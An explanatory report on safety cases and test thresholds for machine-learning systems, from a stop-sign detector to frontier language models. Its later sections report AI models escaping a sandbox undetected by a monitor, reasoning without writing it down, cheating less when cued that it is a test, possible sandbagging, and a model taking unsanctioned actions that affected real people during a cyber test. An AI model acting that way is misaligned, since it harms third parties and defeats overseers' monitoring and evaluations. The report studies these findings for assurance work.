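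When a test set has reached its limit, ease.ml/ci alerts the team, and the team can then give the old images to the developers for development. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Two seconds may be enough to choose a category, but drawing an accurate box around a half-hidden sign takes longer. The team can also photograph rainy scenes only when it rains, so it should start collecting the next set before the current one reaches its limit.

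### Results that retraining can damage

Retraining on more rain images changes weights that the network also uses in dry weather. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. Retraining can make a network lose an ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually mix old and new data in the training set to reduce the risk.

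Suppose the team trains version 16 on extra rain images, and tests it on the sets it used for version 15:

| Test | Misses before | Newly found | Newly missed | Misses after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 90 | 35 | 10 | 65 | Passes |
| Dry roads | 76 | 12 | 24 | 88 | Fails |

Total misses fall from 166 to 153, so version 16 looks better on average. But G2.1 is no longer supported, because 88 misses exceed the limit of 83. A release gate that repeated only the rain test would have passed the model.

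*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends regression tests and a claim that the new version is as safe as the previous one. Such a claim also needs a fixed threshold. If each version's recall may be 0.2 percentage points lower than its predecessor's, ten updates can reduce recall by two points even though each update passes the comparison.

Much of the remaining evidence survives retraining:

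| Evidence | After retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and derivation of the 95% | Reuse | They do not depend on the model's weights |
| Definition of recall and evaluation code | Reuse if the hashes match | A changed file could produce a different score |
| Label checks on old images | Reuse | The images and labels are the same |
| Argument that the training data are balanced and complete | Recheck | New images change the mix |
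| Processing time on the car's computer | Recheck | It should stay the same if the network's structure does |
| Recall, false alarms and robustness | Test again | Any output may have changed |
| Settings of a guard | Test again | Engineers chose them for the old model |

Picardi and colleagues would like to reuse more than this. In transfer learning, developers freeze some layers of a network and retrain the others. Picardi and colleagues propose "transfer assurance", in which the evidence for the frozen layers also remains valid and the team repeats only part of AMLAS, but they have not yet worked out a strategy for it. Freezing layers does not preserve a recall result, because the retrained layers can turn the same intermediate values from the frozen layers into a different answer.

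How to handle updates to a learned component was still an open question in October 2026. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes updates that need only local checks, because the component still meets its agreed interface, from those that invalidate several claims. It says that researchers have yet to develop principled rules for handling such changes. For a stop-sign detector, the interface might specify the format and timing of its output. If the interface also requires 95% recall, only a test can establish that the new model meets that requirement.

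### Finding the affected parts automatically

Software can find outdated evidence if each item lists what went into it. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon propose attaching an "input manifest" to every GSN solution, with the name and version of each input. In their example, a truck's fuel-warning software moves to version 1.1 of its architecture, and a search finds an analysis that still relies on version 1.0. They also suggest tracing indirect inputs. For the stop-sign detector, this would show that the 95% threshold depends on the camera's frame rate, so a new camera would require reviewing the threshold as well as the test. Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented the method or tried it on a real system.

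*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that marks each part of an argument as "revise", "recheck" or "reuse" after a design change. In its example, engineers remove a backup switch from a powered car door that must not open above 15 km/h. The algorithm marks claims that mention the switch for revision. It marks a claim about the connected control unit for rechecking, because that unit may behave differently without the switch. The method is designed to miss nothing, so it also flags parts that the change does not affect. Linking the switch to only the word "switch" in a claim, instead of to the whole claim, reduces these false alarms.

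For ML components, the closest match is the 2022 method of Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, which deals with arguments that the data used to develop a model are sufficient. When the range of possible inputs changes, the method analyses the effects on datasets and performance requirements, qualitatively and quantitatively, and recommends how the safety engineer should respond. The researchers built it into the FASTEN tool and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector. If the ODD of such a detector grew to include people on electric scooters, engineers would need to know which datasets lack them and which requirements now apply to them.

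The method is only semi-automatic, and according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* it works with one specific argument template for ML components. It addresses changes in the inputs, but the dry-road failure of version 16 came from a change in the model.

Still, it deals with a weakness that Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, had identified in earlier work. They reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, which describe 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date:

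- Fifteen approaches find the parts that a change affects directly but do not trace the effects through the argument.
- The review's table marks 17 as prone to false alarms.
- Two assess the impact quantitatively. One of these handles only hardware failure rates, and the other gives no details of the calculation.
- Nine (ten in the table) give no guidance on updating the safety case.
- None handles a change to an assumption about the system's context, so an engineer has to check everything that depends on it by hand.

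Seven approaches recommend verifying the system again after its requirements or design change, but do not explain what to do if the new result is negative, such as when a model misses its recall threshold.

There is little evidence on how much time and money it takes to do this work by hand. Kokaly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which engineers spent an average of 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis. An engineer with that much time for a model retrained weekly would have one to two hours per version. The study did not measure ML safety cases, so the time they need could be quite different. In their review, Cârlan and colleagues repeat an estimate that changing one line of aircraft software costs about $1 million and takes a year, but the estimate comes from a software-security company's blog.

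### Safety performance indicators

The roads can change even if nobody changes the model, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a value beyond the threshold means the claim is violated, but a value within it does not prove the claim true.

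UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred, such as collisions. The company must also use leading indicators, which count warning signs such as unexpected emergency stops. It has to record which version of the system produced the data, so that good results from version 14 are not used as evidence for version 15.

Here is an invented indicator for G2.1, the claim of 95% recall on dry roads. Version 14 had a recall of 96.2% in its test, with a lower bound of 95.4%. After release, each car saves one random camera frame whenever it passes a stop sign on its map in dry daylight. In the first month, the fleet passes 5,000 different signs and the detector misses 400 of them, or 8%.

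Some of those signs may no longer exist, so the team inspects the 400 frames and finds that 90 contain no stop sign. That leaves 310 misses among 4,910 signs. The recall is now 93.7%, and its 95% upper bound is only 94.2%. The team checked only the frames counted as misses, so any remaining map errors are more likely to have raised the measured recall than lowered it.

The indicator contradicts G2.1, and random variation is a very unlikely explanation. The test report is still accurate for its 2,000 images, but those images apparently did not represent the roads where the cars drive. Repeating the test on them would produce another pass. The team has to mark G2.1 as false for these roads, find out how the 310 signs differ from those in the test, and decide what the cars should do in the meantime.

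Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses, from lowering the speed or keeping cars out of certain areas to grounding the fleet. Engineers can then update the model, its training data and the safety case. How long they have depends on the size of the fleet, since a larger fleet misses more signs each day. Ratiu and colleagues also propose "meta-SPIs", which check the indicators. One raises an alarm when an accident happens without prior warning from any lower-level indicator.

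### An indicator that is too lenient

A badly chosen threshold can make an indicator support a claim it should contradict. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses an indicator to update confidence in a traffic-cone detector. In its test, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. Software then examines frames from a driving simulator in groups of ten and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones.

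For a group with eight good frames and two violations, the belief that the indicator holds is 8 / (8 + 2 + 2), or 0.67, compared with 0.83 for ten good frames. The method combines this with the existing belief in the claim about the detector, then applies an additional penalty for violations. In the simulation, belief in the claim fell sharply when the detector missed several partly hidden cones, and recovered slowly. Herd and Heinemann made the fall quick so that a violation would prompt immediate action.

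But suppose every frame contains five cones and the detector always misses two. Its recall is 60%, far below the figure in the test. Since two out of five is less than half, no frame counts as a violation, and belief in the claim moves towards certainty as the car drives on. The indicator can detect sudden, severe failures but cannot show that recall is still near 95.7%. To show that, the team would have to add up the misses over many frames, as in the stop-sign example.

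### Operating without true labels

The cone indicator also depends on the simulator, which knows where every cone is. A car on a real road doesn't, and the map in the stop-sign example covers only signs that somebody has already recorded. Picardi and colleagues suggest several substitutes for true labels:

- Location: if the car is on a British motorway and the detector reports a 30 mph sign, the report is probably wrong.
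- Physical laws: a pedestrian cannot vanish between two frames or jump across the scene.
- Other sensors: if two sensors agreed 98% of the time in development and now agree much less often, at least one may be failing.
- Warning signs: if the car often brakes hard or hands control back to the driver, engineers should look for the cause.

Each of these checks can miss errors. If the detector never finds a pedestrian, there is no detection to disappear between frames, and two cameras can agree because the same glare affects both.

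Drift detectors are even less direct. They compare the model's recent inputs or outputs with those from development and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. Suppose a car used to report 48 stop signs per 100 kilometres and now reports 42. If the roads it drives on still have 50 signs per 100 kilometres, recall has fallen from 96% to 84%. If the car has moved to an area with about 44, recall is still 96%. The team cannot tell which has happened from the output alone, so an alarm should lead them to label a sample of recent images rather than trigger an automatic rollback.

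A drift detector can sometimes check an assumption in the safety case directly. In another example from Picardi and colleagues, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 is acceptable because the dangerous kind of object appears only once in ten hours, so the classifier misclassifies one about once in 77 hours. If the object becomes twice as common, these errors occur about once in 38 hours even though the accuracy has not changed. A drift detector that counts how often the classifier reports the object would reveal the increase.

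Herd and Heinemann similarly suggest using drift detectors to prompt an early review of evidence that the team otherwise updates rarely, such as evidence that the test data are representative. They also suggest letting confidence in old evidence decline until somebody renews it.

### The nuclear-inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* sets out a framework that would connect design, operation and later changes in one safety case. The example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation exceeds a warning level and stops it at a critical level, where it waits for people to retrieve it. The researchers built only part of the framework:

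| Part of the framework | Status |
|---|---|
| Logical checks of the safety controller, for example that it cannot get stuck | Implemented |
| Calculations of risk, such as the probability of entering a forbidden zone | Implemented |
| A plugin that repeats the risk calculations and regenerates the GSN argument when someone changes the properties to be checked | Implemented |
| Tags that connect goals to monitors and estimate the cost of new evidence | Inserted by hand after the plugin has run |
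| Monitors that reopen a goal when an assumption fails or confidence drops too low | Proposed |
| Analysis after an update that sorts goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, and plans the repairs | Proposed |
| Components that use machine learning | Left for later work |

The implemented part therefore covers a controller with fixed rules, where software can exhaustively check a model of the controller's behaviour. It does not cover retrained networks or test scores with a margin of error.

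A regenerated argument can also be current and still wrong, as one of the robot's properties shows. The paper describes this property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Its formula requires only that, at some point in the mission, the robot is in the slower mode while radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second would satisfy the formula. Rerunning the check would not reveal this mismatch.

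## Test thresholds in safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Unlike the stop-sign detector, which performs one task on a known set of roads, a general-purpose language model writes code, drafts contracts and operates other software for anyone with access to it. Its developer can't write an ODD that covers all these uses, and for many tasks there is no list of correct answers to score against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that prompts and tools can change its behaviour. Testing the model without them may therefore reveal little about how a product built on it will behave.

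Safety cases for these models mostly concern specific harms. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to argue that a model will not cause a given harm. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards would prevent it, and a trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause it but consistently won't.

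Inability arguments reverse the direction of the threshold. The stop-sign detector has to score above 95%, whereas a language model has to score below some figure on a test such as a set of hacking exercises. A software fault that prevents the language model from running its code therefore helps it pass by pushing its hacking score towards zero, while a fault that blanks half the detector's test images makes recall fall sharply, and the gate blocks the release.

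### From a cyber risk to a score

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute), wrote their template in claims-arguments-evidence notation. It is a proof of concept with no test results. One branch runs like this:

| Step | Claim | What has to justify the step |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The list of attack types is complete |
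| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The chosen risk models include the easiest attacks |
| Proxy tasks | Performance stays below the apprentice level on two sets of exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them | The exercises and thresholds predict success in real attacks |
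| Evaluation | Performance stays below that level in each test set-up, such as a person using the model or the model working as an agent | The set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use the model |
| Result | The measured score was below the threshold | The test had no material errors and brought out the model's full ability |

The exercises are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system, so software can grade them. Developers test the easiest attacks first because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Nobody can write exercises for attacks that don't exist yet, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

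Goemans and colleagues base the threshold on human performance, ideally by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises. The lane-centring figures, by contrast, came from an acceptable rate of harm. Goemans and colleagues keep the objective qualitative because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk limits for general-purpose AI models.

Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%, so the developer sets the threshold at 40%. Non-experts using the model then solve 15 out of 50, or 30%. This is below the threshold, but the 95% upper confidence bound is above it. They would have to solve 13 or fewer for the bound to fall below 40%. This calculation also treats the 40% as exact, although it comes from an experiment with its own sampling error.

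A model can also provide a good deal of uplift without crossing the chosen threshold. One that raised non-experts' success rate from 10% to 35% would more than triple it and could still pass a large enough test. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that future work should count attacks that become more frequent or larger in scale, as well as attackers who become more skilled.

The requirement also has to state how many attempts the test allows, because an attacker can often try again. A model that solves an exercise on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

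The last row of the table is the hardest to justify. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability because they use poor prompts, give it too few tools or skip fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep improving all three until the gains become small. An attacker with a private collection of software vulnerabilities might still get more out of the model than the testers did, so Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold conservatively, which amounts to a safety margin. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose exercises the model does badly on.

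### When the score is above the threshold

Suppose the non-experts solve 30 of the 50 exercises with the model's help. The claim about that set of exercises is then false, and the claim about attacks on infrastructure loses its support. The objective also loses its support, because it requires every risk model to be acceptable. The developer can no longer cite the model's inability as grounds for accepting this risk. The result doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, though, since solving exercises is easier than attacking a power station.

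The template is unclear about whether a model must score low on both sets of tasks or only one. It calls the exercises adequate if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" rules out the risk, which could mean that one low score is enough. The safer reading requires low scores on both, because a model that is bad at finding vulnerabilities but good at exploiting them could still help an attacker who starts from a published vulnerability.

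A developer could try to retrain the model to be worse at hacking, but this would also weaken skills that defenders use. The other option is to switch to a control argument. The hacking score would still be accurate, but the safety case would depend on how often the safeguards fail, so it would need different evidence.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakening in many of the properties that let monitors, one type of safeguard, catch a misbehaving AI agent. In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its safeguards, succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out in the least protected sandbox, compared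 with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report on the tests (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Undetected escapes were about 16% of all runs. A claim that the monitor can stop an escape must rest on the 45% figure, because it has to hold when the model does try. A claim that the model rarely escapes could rest on the 16% figure, but only if the model refuses as often in real use as in tests.

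The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. Monitors that also read a model's reasoning have more evidence, if the model writes that reasoning down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes.

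### Claims connected to live metrics

A score can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because someone builds better tools around it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) addresses such changes. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the 2024 paper combines automatically checkable arguments with safety performance indicators to semi-automate revisions of the safety case, and demonstrates this on a cyber example.

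For the invented hacking threshold of 40%, an indicator might be the best score anyone has achieved on the exercises with an agent built on the model. The developer could set an alarm at 30%. If a new agent scores 33%, the alarm flags the inability claim for review before the threshold is crossed, even though the original test report has not changed.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers four reusable argument patterns of its own. One covers hazards that developers discover through testing, another compares a system with an existing one where no correct answers exist, and a third combines several numerical thresholds. The fourth, for systems that keep changing, is the most relevant to live metrics. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a named update, and the developer supports it with:

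- a formal change-control procedure, including the means to roll back the update;
- a comparison showing no statistically significant loss of safety against the previous version or an alternative system;
- indicators that stay within limits set in advance;
- an audit trail showing that somebody revalidated and approved the revised safety case.

Evidence must include a timestamp and a link to earlier versions. The indicators serve the same purpose as the error limits in Zhao's chatbot example, but here they support a stated claim about the update.

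The comparison can miss a real increase in harmful answers because it passes any update that is not statistically significantly worse. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 10 of 500 test prompts and the new version to 18. The rate has risen from 2% to 3.6%, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the update passes. A smaller test would be even easier to pass. The developer should set the largest acceptable increase in advance and show that the true increase is below it. In this example, the 95% upper bound on the increase is about 3.3 percentage points, so the update would fail if the limit were one point. The pattern for comparing systems without correct answers includes such a limit.

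The paper tried out that comparison pattern in a pilot for government tenders, in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% between two humans. The limit was 5%, and the paper concludes that the AI-assisted process can be safely adopted.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On 200 tenders, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. The paper reports 95% confidence that inconsistency is below 5%, but six inconsistent tenders out of 200 would give an upper bound of about 5.8%. The reported confidence is possible only if the analysis counted something smaller than a tender, such as individual scores, and scores for the same tender are unlikely to be independent. The paper also defines the tested quantity as the difference between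 the two processes, which is −0.2 points, but then uses 2.8%. Even consistent scores can be wrong, because two reviewers who share a bias will agree with each other.

The case study does not test live indicators or a model update. The paper lists further limits: the volume of operational data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically, differences between regulators, and evaluations that others cannot easily reproduce. At most 10% of the 112 studies it reviews connect claims to monitoring in operation.

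### When a model suspects a test

Trustworthiness arguments rely on tests of how a model tends to behave. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic based its argument partly on its belief that the model has no dangerous coherent goals. Such tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) casts doubt on that condition. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.)

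A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and the figure does not show that the model behaved any differently as a result. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. If the model raised the same question in 96% of ordinary jobs, raising it would not distinguish the two.

Because 96% of runs showed signs of suspicion, the test contains very few runs without them. In a hypothetical test of 500 runs, there would be 20. If the model behaved well in all 20, the 95% upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour when unsuspicious would still be 14%. Some of those 20 runs might also involve suspicion that the testers failed to detect. The test mainly measures how the model acts when it has considered that somebody may be testing it, while the safety case's claim is about how it acts in use, and this mismatch is an undercutting defeater.

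A model's suspicion that it is being tested may change its behaviour. LessWrong user peralice (2026) examined this in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) was put in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If a safety case had set the maximum cheating rate at 10%, adding the line would have changed Fable 5.2's result from a fail to a pass. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it tentative.

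In its own audit, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of test awareness and found awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate, nobody knows how much to adjust the scores. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how often suspicion is harmless.

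Bad test results do not need to be discounted in the way good ones do. In July 2026, the UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a capture-the-flag challenge with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. A month earlier, Anthropic had ranked Mythos 5 as better behaved in tests than most earlier Claude models, while noting that it sometimes acted recklessly. Such a ranking does not establish an upper limit on how often a model acts recklessly.

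The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

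Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Only better training would support a claim about behaviour in use. Repeating the test with and without cues that it is a test could help distinguish the two explanations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment and live monitoring.

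The danger for inability arguments is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. The 96% result weakens the assumption that a model would not notice an opportunity to sandbag, but it comes from a test of behaviour, so it is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 held back on tests of ability. The template's main check is to fine-tune the model to perform well, though according to the template this can also fail to bring out a hidden ability.

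### Thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 releases

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal, sketches an inability argument based on "capability red lines" that a model must not cross. In practice, the clearest case of test results changing a release is Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's April 2026 system card, which reports its safety tests, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available because of its "large increase in capabilities". It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. This is equivalent to narrowing a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), but it restricts who can use the model rather than which roads a vehicle can use. However, Anthropic's stated reason was a broad improvement across many benchmarks, not a single score that crossed a published threshold.

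By September, Anthropic had moved to adding safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the generally available form, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. For those tasks, the safety of the general release depends on control, so the relevant evidence is how well the safeguards work.

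In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the company's second biology threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have triggered the threshold.

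Without an answer, a reader can see that 15 days is more than 8.4 but not how close it is to the limit. Goemans and colleagues reasonably avoid numerical risk limits, since a precise figure could suggest a rigour that the evidence lacks. A developer can still name in advance the test results that would trigger a fuller review. For instance, the biology exercise could have had such a trigger for feasibility scores.

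Mowshowitz also disputes the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold called Autonomy Threat Model 2. He cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If a threshold depends on an estimate with such a wide range, the developer also has to decide in advance whether to compare the central figure or the upper end with the threshold.
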